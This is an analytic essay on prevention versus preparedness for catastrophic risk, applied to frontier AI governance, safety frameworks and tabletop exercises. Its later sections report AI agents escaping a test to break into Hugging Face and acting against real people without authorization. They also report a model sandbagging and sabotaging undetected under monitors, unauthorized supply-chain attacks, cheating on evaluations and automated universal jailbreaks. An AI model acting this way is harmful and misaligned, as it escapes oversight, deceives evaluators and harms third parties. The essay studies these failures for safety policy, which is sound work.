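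The same average loss can come mostly from a few unrecoverable disasters. Suppose 95% of these disasters each cause a loss of 20 units and are recoverable, while the other 5% each cause a loss of 1,620 units and are unrecoverable. The average is still 100, because 0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 1,620 = 19 + 81, but the unrecoverable disasters now account for 81% of the expected loss.

| Measure | Expected recoverable loss | Expected unrecoverable loss | Total |
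|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.76 | 3.24 | 4.00 |
| Halve the recoverable losses | 0.38 | 3.24 | 3.62 |
| Eliminate the recoverable losses | 0 | 3.24 | 3.24 |
| Halve the share of disasters that become unrecoverable | 0.78 | 1.62 | 2.40 |
| Halve the chance of any disaster | 0.38 | 1.62 | 2.00 |

Preparedness that helps only with recoverable disasters looks weak, since even a perfect version leaves 3.24. Halving the chance of disaster leaves 2, which strongly favors prevention if it stops both kinds of disaster equally well. But a customer check that stops half the attacks by amateurs, and none by a capable government, might halve only the recoverable disasters, which would also leave 3.62. Preparedness does much better if it can keep a disaster from becoming unrecoverable. Cutting the unrecoverable share from 5% to 2.5% leaves 2.40, which is not much worse than halving the chance.

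The figure of 1,620 is also hard to defend, since it assigns a number to a loss that nobody can recover from. If the right figure were ten times as high, the expected loss would be 33.16, and halving the recoverable losses would reduce it by about 1%.

Banks and insurers often use value-at-risk instead of the average loss. This is the loss they expect to exceed only in, say, the worst 1 year in 200. In the example, an unrecoverable disaster comes about once in 500 years, so value-at-risk is 20 and the 1,620 doesn't affect it. Tail value-at-risk, which averages the losses over those worst years, is 660. Chong shows that the choice between the two measures can change the best strategy. In his model, which has one possible loss of a known size, a planner who uses value-at-risk should either do nothing, only lower the chance of the loss until it drops below the threshold, or only reduce the size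 of the loss. A planner who uses tail value-at-risk may do best by both lowering the chance and reducing the size.

Caution doesn't always favor prevention either. A planner who spends 1 unit on prevention and suffers the disaster anyway ends up 101 units worse off instead of 100, while preparedness reduces the loss in the case that a cautious planner fears. This helps explain why, in a 1985 result by Georges Dionne and Louis Eeckhoudt that Chong describes, greater risk aversion raises spending on self-insurance more reliably than spending on self-protection.

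### When one changes the cost of the other

The costs of x and y often affect each other, though the model treats them as separate. In Chong's cyber example, prevention and recovery may need the same few engineers, so doing more of one makes the other more expensive. But a security upgrade can also make both cheaper if they share its setup costs. For example, a utility can use one list of all its control computers both to find flaws and to plan repairs.

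Ihori and McGuire (2008), in *National Adversity*, also found that when prevention makes disasters rarer, people can prepare for them by storing less each year. Their example is an imaginary island that floods every other year without dikes, every 6 years with 6-foot dikes and every 11 years with 15-foot dikes. The islanders store food in dry years for the flood years. To have 100 pounds ready for each flood, they must put aside 100 pounds every dry year without dikes, 20 pounds with the lower dikes and 10 pounds with the higher ones.

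Ehrlich and Becker remarked in passing that the cost of self-insurance does not depend on the risk. Ihori and McGuire call this "surely a mistake", because a stockpile for a famine every 7 years costs more than one for a famine every 25. They are right about supplies that people use up, but a concrete shelter costs much the same to build whether its owners need it once or five times. The simple model is therefore a reasonable approximation for shelters.

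The island may also go without dikes if separate agencies run prevention and preparedness. Once the food agency has arranged full compensation for every flood, the islanders are as well off in wet years as in dry ones, so the dike agency sees no reason to build. It overlooks that dikes would let the islanders set aside less food in dry years. Ihori and McGuire show that, if the food agency can store food at a fair and constant price, an uncoordinated government will spend nothing on prevention. They call this self-inflicted moral hazard and conclude that governments give too little attention to lowering the chance of wars and catastrophes. Their result depends on full compensation, which no stockpile can provide for deaths. A milder version seems plausible wherever one ministry regulates a technology and another deals with the damage it causes.

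### Three barriers to extinction

The worked example treated "unrecoverable" as a single category. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides the path to human extinction into three stages. A catastrophe has to start, spread to the whole world, and then kill the last survivors or leave them unable to recover in the long run. In the paper's terms, prevention can stop it at the first stage, response at the second and resilience at the third. Preparedness can contribute to both response, which in the paper includes damage-limiting work done in advance, and resilience, which means humanity's ability to survive and rebuild after a global catastrophe.

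The chance of extinction from a given risk is then

P = c × g × e

where c is the chance that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that a catastrophe, once it has started, becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe then ends in extinction. For an engineered virus, c covers its release, g covers the failure to contain the outbreak, and e depends partly on whether submarine crews and isolated peoples escape infection.

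Because P is the product of c, g and e, the same percentage cut in any of them has the same effect on P. Suppose c is 10%, g is 20% and e is 5%, so that P is 0.1%. Halving any one of them reduces P to 0.05%. But taking one percentage point off c lowers P by a tenth, while taking one off g lowers it by a twentieth and taking one off e lowers it by a fifth. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise planners to ask how many times they can halve each factor, rather than how many points they can take off it. This is the percentage rule from Ehrlich and Becker's problem with a third term added.

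A factor close to 1 is often hard to halve. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, the damage is almost certain to be global, so g is near 1 and money spent on stopping the spread would be mostly wasted. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would instead spend the money on finding and deflecting asteroids, which lowers c, and on securing food production, which lowers e. An epidemic, by contrast, grows in many steps, so people have several chances to interrupt it.

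*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models catastrophic financial losses that happen instantly and cannot be reversed, so they leave as little time to react as the asteroid does. If such losses occur at rate Λ, the chance of at least one in a period of length T is 1 − e^(−ΛT), where e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not the extinction factor. A monitor that reacts after detecting a loss is always too late to stop it, but a hard limit on trades before they reach the market can lower Λ. The paper's theorem concerns only controls that operate while the system runs, though, and a bank with enough capital might still survive the loss.

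When all three barriers have a decent chance of stopping a risk, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend spending on each of them, because the cheapest improvements to one barrier run out and further money then does more good elsewhere. This holds only for a fairly large budget. A small one may run out before the cheap improvements to a single barrier do, in which case it should all go to that barrier.

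The formula also covers only extinction. Halving c prevents half of the catastrophes that would have killed millions without causing extinction, while halving e prevents none of them. With the invented figures, only 1 catastrophe in 100 ends in extinction, so someone who counts deaths in this century would give prevention much more weight than the formula does. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term future would accept the formula's equal weighting. Neither calculation covers a gradual loss of human influence, which could happen without the first stage.

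### When nobody knows the probabilities

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite estimates from 0.00003% to 5% for different scenarios that could end in the irreversible collapse of civilization. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, which uses a similar sequence of stages, gives no numerical probability. A planner can still apply the percentage rule without an accurate starting chance. If the true chance is ten times what the planner believes at every level of spending, p′(x) and p(x) are both ten times as large and their ratio stays the same, so the error does not change how the planner should divide a fixed budget.

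The chance of the loss does change how big the budget should be. With the costs from the worked example, a planner should spend nothing if the chance without prevention is 0.4%, about 0.59 units each on prevention and preparedness if it is 4%, and about 2.4 units each if it is 40%. Two people who agree about the split can therefore still disagree about whether to spend anything, because they estimate the chance differently.

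The percentages themselves are harder to estimate. A power company can cut the supply to a hospital wing and see how long the generators last, but nobody can rerun a decade without a particular safeguard and count the extra catastrophes. Preparedness may therefore look better than prevention simply because its effects are easier to measure, although a generator test is a poor guide to an event that also stops fuel deliveries.

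The model does not account for knowledge improving with time. Courbage and colleagues therefore treat precaution as a separate problem, in which people act against a possible harm on limited information that may later become more complete. This makes it more valuable to take steps that leave room to change course, such as making a vaccine and storing it, which some advisers raised as an option during the swine flu scare of 1976. But waiting to learn more is a poor plan if an unrecoverable event could happen first.

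### Failures common to several layers

Multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards can badly understate the risk if their failures are correlated. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, so that whatever defeats one defeats all of them, the chance is still 10%, ten times the failure rate of a single safeguard that fails 1% of the time.

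Even a small correlation between failures greatly increases the chance that every safeguard fails. Suppose that each of ten safeguards fails 10% of the time, including the 1% of the time when a common cause disables all ten at once, and that they otherwise fail independently. The chance that all ten fail is then almost exactly 1%, about a hundred million times what it would be if all their failures were independent. Adding an eleventh safeguard with the same weakness would barely reduce it.

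The 2011 disaster at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, an example in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), had a common cause of this kind. An earthquake cut off external power, and the resulting tsunami disabled the emergency generators and several backup batteries. Besides having spares, nuclear engineers try to make their safety layers independent and different in design. According to the same source, spare hardware helps less with frontier AI, and the failure rates of AI safeguards are harder to assess.

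Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems behave safely against seven general ways in which such techniques could fail. They tentatively concluded that the techniques share many weaknesses, though with notable variation. One shared weakness is that developers may be unwilling to adopt safety measures that make a product less useful. In many cases, Dung and Mai recommend working on a technique that fails for different reasons from the others, even if it fails more often. Their analysis was theoretical, so they did not measure how strongly the failures are correlated.

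*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus in which five coding agents, running 23 AI models, wrote 48 versions of the same program, many of which shared failures. The paper also cites evidence that more capable models make more correlated errors. If related models write, guard and test a power grid's control software, they may all miss the same flaw. If the repair crew also relies on a related model to plan the restart, prevention and preparedness can fail for the same reason.

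The formula P = c × g × e still holds when barriers share failures. The factor g is the chance of global spread given that prevention has already failed, so a correct estimate of g would include the effects of whatever defeated prevention. The result is wrong when each barrier is estimated under ordinary conditions and the estimates are then multiplied. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that the same institutions and infrastructure may support both preventive control and recovery. For example, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that planners shouldn't keep their plan for a power outage on a computer.

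One disaster can also weaken the barriers against another. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that in the deadliest accident in aviation history, two planes collided on an airport runway after a terrorist attack at another airport had diverted traffic to theirs. The congestion made it impossible to keep taxiing and departing planes on separate routes.

### Measures that change both terms

Many measures affect both the chance and the loss. Chong credits a 1998 paper by Lee with adding such measures to the theory. If a planner spends z on one of them, the expected loss is p(z)L(z), and the condition for the best amount becomes

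−p′(z)L(z) − p(z)L′(z) = 1

The first term is the saving from a lower chance of loss, and the second is the saving from a smaller loss. An analyst who classifies the measure as only prevention or only preparedness will count just one of these savings and invest too little in the measure.

Preparedness can lower the chance of a loss by deterring attacks. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) argues that resilient food, medicine and power supplies, together with credible plans for containing AI systems, would make a takeover harder for a hostile AI to plan and so might discourage an attempt. In the worked example, if preparedness halves the loss and also deters a quarter of attackers, the expected loss falls to 0.03 × 50 = 1.5 instead of 2. But deterrence works only on an attacker who knows about the preparations and takes them into account. It doesn't prevent accidents, and a human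 attacker may choose a less prepared city.

Prevention can also deter attackers. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* models a preventive control of strength k, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), that removes a share k of attackers' opportunities. The control also makes attacks less rewarding, so attackers' effort is proportional to 1 − k. The rate of catastrophic losses is therefore proportional to (1 − k)², and a control at half strength cuts it by three-quarters. That figure assumes that attackers adjust their effort smoothly in this way.

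Preparation can also make the event more likely. Ehrlich and Becker recognized a version of this problem in insurance. The blog Healthcare Economist explains that customers have a reason to take precautions their insurer can see, because these lower the premium. When the insurer can't see them, customers take less care because insurance reduces their loss. A government or company that trusts its emergency plans could likewise accept a more dangerous technology. Some preparations, such as research on dangerous germs, also carry risks of their own.

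To allow for this, the chance has to depend on both kinds of spending, so the expected loss becomes p(x, y)L(y). Preparedness still helps as long as it shrinks the loss by a larger factor than it raises the chance. If it halves the loss in the example but raises the yearly chance from 4% to 6%, the expected loss is 3, which is better than 4 but worse than the 2 expected if the chance had stayed at 4%. At 8%, the expected loss is 4 again. The break-even chance is lower if the preparation helps only with recoverable disasters. Halving those losses saves 0.38 units, and a rise in the yearly chance from 4% to about 4.4% cancels that saving.

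## How AI governance tries to prevent catastrophe

Governments and developers can act to prevent catastrophe at several stages before anyone can misuse a frontier model or lose control of it. A government can forbid the training run. Once the model exists, its developer can test it, build in safeguards against misuse, secure its weights and choose who may use it.

| Measure | When it applies | Who enforces it |
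|---|---|---|
| Limit or ban on training | A training run would pass a set amount of computing power or a set level of ability | A government, or several governments under a treaty |
| Tests before release | A developer plans to release a model or use it widely in-house | The developer, sometimes with outside testers |
| Safeguards against misuse | Tests suggest that the model could help someone do serious harm | The developer, by training the model to refuse and by monitoring its use |
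| Security for model weights | The model would be dangerous in a thief's hands | The developer |
| Restricted release | A capability would help attackers as well as defenders | The developer, by selecting customers |

In every row of the table except the first, the main enforcer is a company that also profits from the release. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and the EU has a code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices fit both. But these rules largely let each company decide how much risk is acceptable.

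Regulators often define limits on training by computing power, because they can measure it before anyone knows what the model can do. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, which places extra duties on the developer but does not ban the model. Such limits become less strict over time because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If training became twice as efficient every year, a limit fixed today would in three years permit a model as capable as one that now takes eight times the limit to train.

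Tests can miss what a model can do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that agents' measured ability changes when testers give them more computing power. It also found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Testing can also cause harm. During one routine AISI evaluation in 2026, agents took sustained action against real people and organizations without authorization.

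Misuse safeguards have to hold against everyone who attacks them. In February 2026 AISI described an automated attack that worked against the best-defended systems. It generates universal jailbreaks, inputs that get around a model's safeguards on a wide range of requests. Protecting model weights from theft is harder still, since a thief needs to succeed only once and the company can't recall a copied file. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an account of Anthropic's 2026 policy, the research organization RAND considers robust protection against state-level attackers "currently not possible" without help from national security agencies.

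Restricting access to a model works only until another developer makes the same capability available to everyone. In mid-2026, AISI found that recent open-weight models were roughly as capable at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

### What OpenAI's framework requires

Companies combine these measures through if-then commitments, which are promises to apply stated safeguards, or to stop, if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous capability. They let people who disagree about when a danger will arise agree on what to do when it does. Someone who thinks AI-designed pathogens are decades away gives up little by promising to stop if a model can design one.

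Despite its name, nearly all of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 2025) is about prevention. It covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI closely tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria: it must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and the harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. The last criterion largely explains why the framework is preventive, because it selects the risks that a response afterward can do least to address.

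Three kinds of capability currently qualify, each with two levels:

| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering process without a person |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without a person, or devises and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal |
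| AI self-improvement | Matches giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

OpenAI must have security controls in place while it develops a model rated High. If the rating is for biology or cyber, it must also have safeguards against misuse before releasing the model. If the rating is for cyber, it needs safeguards against the model's own misbehavior as well before using the model on a large scale internally.

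At the Critical level in all three categories, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework contains almost no preparedness measures, though OpenAI commits to contributing to pandemic preparedness at the Critical level for biology and to better cyberdefense at the High level for cyber.

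To apply the levels, OpenAI first runs automated tests on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, since an attacker might find a way around the refusals. If the scores exceed a threshold that OpenAI set beforehand, an internal Safety Advisory Group can order deeper study or declare that the model has reached the level. The group then reviews a report on the planned safeguards and recommends whether to release the model. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.

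OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, judges that doing so doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stays more protective than the rival. The clause has some justification, because a safeguard on one model prevents little if an attacker can use another. But two companies with similar clauses could each cite the other as a reason to lower their safeguards.

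### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's early policy had the clearest if-then commitment. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0, released in early 2026. It argued that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, since a careful company that falls behind loses its influence over how the technology develops. It kept its existing safeguards but turned some of the harder future ones, including a RAND security standard, into recommendations for the whole industry.

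In place of the pause, Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports, which assess its overall risk, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists its goals. The table of contents of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, also lists external review and an appendix of commitments related to competitors. A roadmap is easier to change than a promise to stop. In April, for instance, Anthropic recorded that it had launched ambitious research projects, and it replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals.

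Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had earlier written a report called *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he says he pushed for the change for about a year, takes significant responsibility for it, and says some of the old requirements distorted Anthropic's safety work. One commenter on that post objected that Anthropic employees had repeatedly described the old policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some no longer believed any company's safety commitments. Both sides have a point. A promise is a poor safeguard if keeping it would hurt the company too much, but if-then commitments exist to bind a company when it has strong reasons to break them.

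The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" for misuse, AI research and models that might undermine human control. When a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before releasing the model. For some AI research levels, it also does this before large-scale internal use. Like Anthropic, the company presents some safeguards as recommendations for the industry, because they achieve little if only one developer adopts them.

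Of the three companies, OpenAI had the bluntest written rule for its top level in 2026, and it was also the first that had to use its rule.

### The first models rated Critical

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI admitted that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. A few weeks later, the company was testing Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the break-in. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

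OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how much time and computing power its precautions took. After the break-in, the company paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer. New automated monitors checked the models' activity, and staff were expected to pause the work if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alarm about a critical security boundary was false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. Jakob Pachocki, the chief scientist, told reporters that OpenAI also felt urgency to prepare for the same developments outside the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules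 post-Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, rated the model Critical. In tests by experts, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and used them to run commands on the computer running it. The same announcement declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release, and GPT-6 Astra came out two days later. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work.

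Whether this was the halt that the framework called for is debatable. Some of Astra's development stopped, at real cost, and the largest run resumed only after OpenAI had set new requirements. That looks like an if-then commitment working as intended, but smaller-scale training continued throughout. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out that the 2025 framework did not define a Critical standard. OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but in August 2026 it was still promising a revision. The company therefore decided what its commitment required after the triggering condition had begun to be met, and judged for itself that it had complied.

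The evidence on the safeguards is mixed. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with forbidden cyber tasks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test with tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol went after them in 56% of trials, while Astra never did.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI later added a note that finding no failures in its tests does not establish reliability in other settings. Later in September, AISI reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely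 on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's description of Astra as its most aligned model, though the two organizations ran different tests.

The capability is much less in doubt. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside security test, found that the success rate on its hard challenges rose from 17% with Sol to 39% with Astra, although neither model solved any in the top "Elite" tier. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and rated it Critical too.

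On December 1 AISI published results for both models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that, unlike the institute's earlier networks, this one had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. It had taken five months to design, build and secure, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, whose figures are:

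| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI concluded that the results support the Critical rating for both models. Henry de Zoete, its chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the network to hold for much longer. The conditions favored the attacker because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no defenders were fighting back, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The test therefore measured what someone could do after stealing the weights or getting past every safeguard, and is no evidence that the safeguards fail. Even so, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their resilience at once, which suggests it did not want to rely on OpenAI's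 safeguards alone.

### When there is no second attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that frameworks like these can't work for the most dangerous systems. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is about superintelligence, AI that is far better than people at almost every mental task. They argue that engineers train modern AI systems without understanding what goes on inside them, so the systems end up with goals that nobody chose. In their view, a superintelligence with such goals would use the Earth's resources in ways that leave no room for people, and it would win any conflict.

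Engineers normally learn from failure. When a bridge collapses, they find out why and build the next one better. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that researchers can't rely on this with superintelligence, because they can test their methods only on systems too weak to take over, and the methods must then work the first time on a system that is strong enough. They compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach to repair after launch. In the formula from the previous section, P = c × g × e, they believe that g and e are close to 1 for this risk, so that only lowering c helps.

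One reply is that there may be a wide range of capability between "too weak" and "strong enough". If AI systems improve gradually, partial failures such as the Hugging Face break-in will come first and teach developers something, as they did at OpenAI. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that lessons from weaker systems may not carry over, because a system that could win has options and reasons to hide its aims that a weaker one lacks. Astra gives this answer some support, since OpenAI acknowledges that the model's awareness of being tested limits what its alignment tests can show, and that problem probably gets worse as models improve. But it doesn't follow that the first serious failure will be irrecoverable. The argument for putting prevention first requires that claim to be true, or at least substantially likely, and nobody has a way to test it safely.

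Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty that stops the AI race entirely. They suggest international monitoring of any cluster of more than eight of 2024's most advanced chips, which would cover equipment far smaller than any frontier data center. They would also end the publication of research that makes AI more efficient, and they accept that governments might have to destroy an illegal data center by force.

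In 2026, members of Congress proposed pausing or banning superintelligence. Unlike a company's framework, a federal law could bind all American developers at once, so that none of them would lose ground to another by obeying. It would still need a test for when a model is too close to superintelligence, and it would not bind developers in China. A limit on computing power is the easiest test to enforce, but it would need frequent tightening for the reason given above.

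### The vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a more general case for prevention in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed), and nobody has yet drawn a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom hypothesizes that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make devastation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

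The default condition has three features: states can't reliably stop small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, the world can't reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilization if they could. Bostrom's best-known example is "easy nukes". Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories, but physicists could not have known that in advance. If anyone could have made one with glass, metal and a battery, banning them would not have been enough.

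Policing that would be superb against any ordinary crime can still fail to prevent catastrophe when many people have the means to cause one. Suppose, using invented figures, that a million people have the means and 10 of them try each year. If the police stop 95% of attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40% a year. If they stop 99.9%, the yearly chance falls to about 1%, but over 50 years and 500 attempts it is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%. At that rate, civilization has only about a 37% chance of lasting a century.

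Bostrom considers four ways to make such a world safe: restricting the technology, changing the range of people's motives, building extremely effective preventive policing, and building effective global governance. Restricting one technology may work if someone recognizes the danger in time, but Bostrom doubts that the world could or should stop technological development in general. That leaves policing and governance as the general solutions. To illustrate the policing, he describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software monitors the recordings, and officers step in when it flags something suspicious.

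In Anderson's terms this surveillance is preemption, since it acts on everybody before anyone has formed a plan. Bostrom does not recommend building it now, and he notes that a state with such powers could itself cause a catastrophe by becoming tyrannical. He also leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. Much depends on how well a society can defend itself. If it can detect any new pathogen within days and protect people from it, a cheap way of making pathogens is no longer a black ball. Someone who expects preparedness to work that well has little reason to accept the surveillance.

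### Precaution in every direction

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that strong versions of the precautionary principle, which demand action against any possible serious harm until someone proves safety, give no guidance because every option carries risks. Forbidding nuclear power may mean burning more coal, and holding back a new drug until it is certainly safe may kill patients who needed it. Such a principle therefore forbids regulating, not regulating and everything in between. Sunstein argues that people think it gives guidance only because they notice some dangers, usually new or vivid ones, and overlook the rest.

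Applied to AI, the objection is that a pause harms people too. A delayed model might have found a treatment or fixed flaws in a hospital's software before criminals exploited them. If a pause costs the equivalent of $1 trillion and someone values the catastrophe it might avert at $1,000 trillion, the pause is worth it if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than a tenth of a percentage point. If someone places no limit on the value lost in extinction, any reduction in its probability justifies any cost. But anyone who thinks AI might prevent extinction from another cause can use the same calculation to argue for speeding up.

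When the worst outcome is catastrophic and nobody can assign probabilities, Sunstein thinks it can be reasonable to choose the course whose worst case is least bad, provided that regulators consider the downsides of that choice. He calls a version of this the Anti-Catastrophe Principle. It doesn't settle the argument about AI, because people disagree about which course has the worst worst case. But it does make both sides compare the harms, and human extinction would be permanent, whereas a delayed medicine can still arrive later.

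False alarms are a more routine problem. OpenAI warns that Astra's monitors may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity and some long tasks that have nothing to do with hacking. False alarms are hard to avoid when attacks are rare. If 10 of a million daily tasks are attacks, a monitor that catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 1 in every 1,000 other tasks will raise about 1,000 false alarms a day, and more than 99% of its alarms will be false. Staff who see that many false alarms may stop checking closely and miss the real attacks.

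Developers can reduce the harm from false alarms by checking flagged tasks with a second, more expensive monitor, as OpenAI does internally, or by giving trusted defenders wider access. A false alarm that pauses one user's task does much less harm than one that pauses an industry. For industry-wide pauses, officials can follow the advice auditors gave after the swine flu campaign and set a date for reconsidering the decision.

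### Rivals who can't check each other

One developer can do little to prevent a catastrophe if the others carry on. Suppose five companies are each building a system with an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. If one company stops, the chance is still 34%, and that company has given up its profits and influence. An agreement among all five would help far more, but each would want proof that the others were keeping to it.

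It is hard to prove that rivals have stopped developing more capable AI. In *Governance of superintelligence*, a 2023 essay, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, then leaders of OpenAI, argued that stopping superintelligence would take something like global surveillance, and that even this might not work. They had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but a better training method does fit in a few pages of notes, so no inspector can be sure that a rival hasn't found one.

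Supporters of a treaty reply that inspectors could count chips and meter power, which is easier than monitoring ideas. Training a frontier model takes a great many specialized chips, which very few companies can make, in data centers that use as much electricity as a city. But inspectors can't easily tell from outside whether a data center is training a forbidden model or serving customers with a permitted one, and the method becomes less effective as training gets more efficient.

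OpenAI's position has changed. On November 30, 2026, Altman, Brockman and the company proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each threshold, and the first check would be whether people can still monitor the model. The proposal does not specify where the first threshold lies or what would count as passing. Like Anthropic's rewritten policy, it is based on the argument that a company that holds back alone falls behind its competitors.

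### Success that nobody sees

Successful prevention is also politically vulnerable because the public can't see it working. People see an ordinary year and a large bill whether a safeguard stopped a catastrophe or there was never going to be one. Governments can therefore easily cut a program that works, and they have trouble ending one that doesn't.

Developers can get some evidence of whether a safeguard works from near misses and from deliberate attempts to defeat it. When OpenAI reran the conditions of the Hugging Face break-in, it concluded that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in, but nobody had applied them to the test in which it happened. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company also concluded that isolated computing environments alone, which had seemed adequate before the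 incident, could not contain its most capable models.

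## What scenarios and exercises do

Officials rehearse emergency plans to find flaws that might otherwise go unnoticed for years. The cheapest rehearsal is a tabletop exercise, in which officials or staff talk through an invented emergency and decide what they would do. It needs a room, a script and a few hours, while a full-scale exercise may need fire crews, hospitals and soldiers.

### How a tabletop exercise works

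Suppose a state government wants to rehearse an AI-aided attack on its power grid. The organizers first decide what to test, because the story has to make the players deal with it. If they want to know who can order an AI company to cut off an agent, the agent must still be running when the exercise begins. They then add details to make the story believable. *The myth of preparedness*, an essay about British exercises, quotes a script that opens at 16:15 on a cold, dry Wednesday, with a light breeze and a temperature of 7°C.

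Next, the organizers assign roles. The head of the grid company might play herself, while a retired official plays the governor. An AI company employee should represent the AI company, since an outsider would have to guess how quickly it can suspend a customer. Controllers stay outside the story and answer the players' questions.

The controllers release new information in stages, through updates that organizers call "injects", as Eden (2020) explains in *U.S. Planning for Pandemics and Large-Scale Nuclear War*. At 6 p.m. the players learn that a dozen substations have gone dark. Half an hour later, engineers suspect an AI agent. At 7:30 the AI company suspends the attackers' account, but the attack continues, which suggests that the attackers are running another copy of the model elsewhere.

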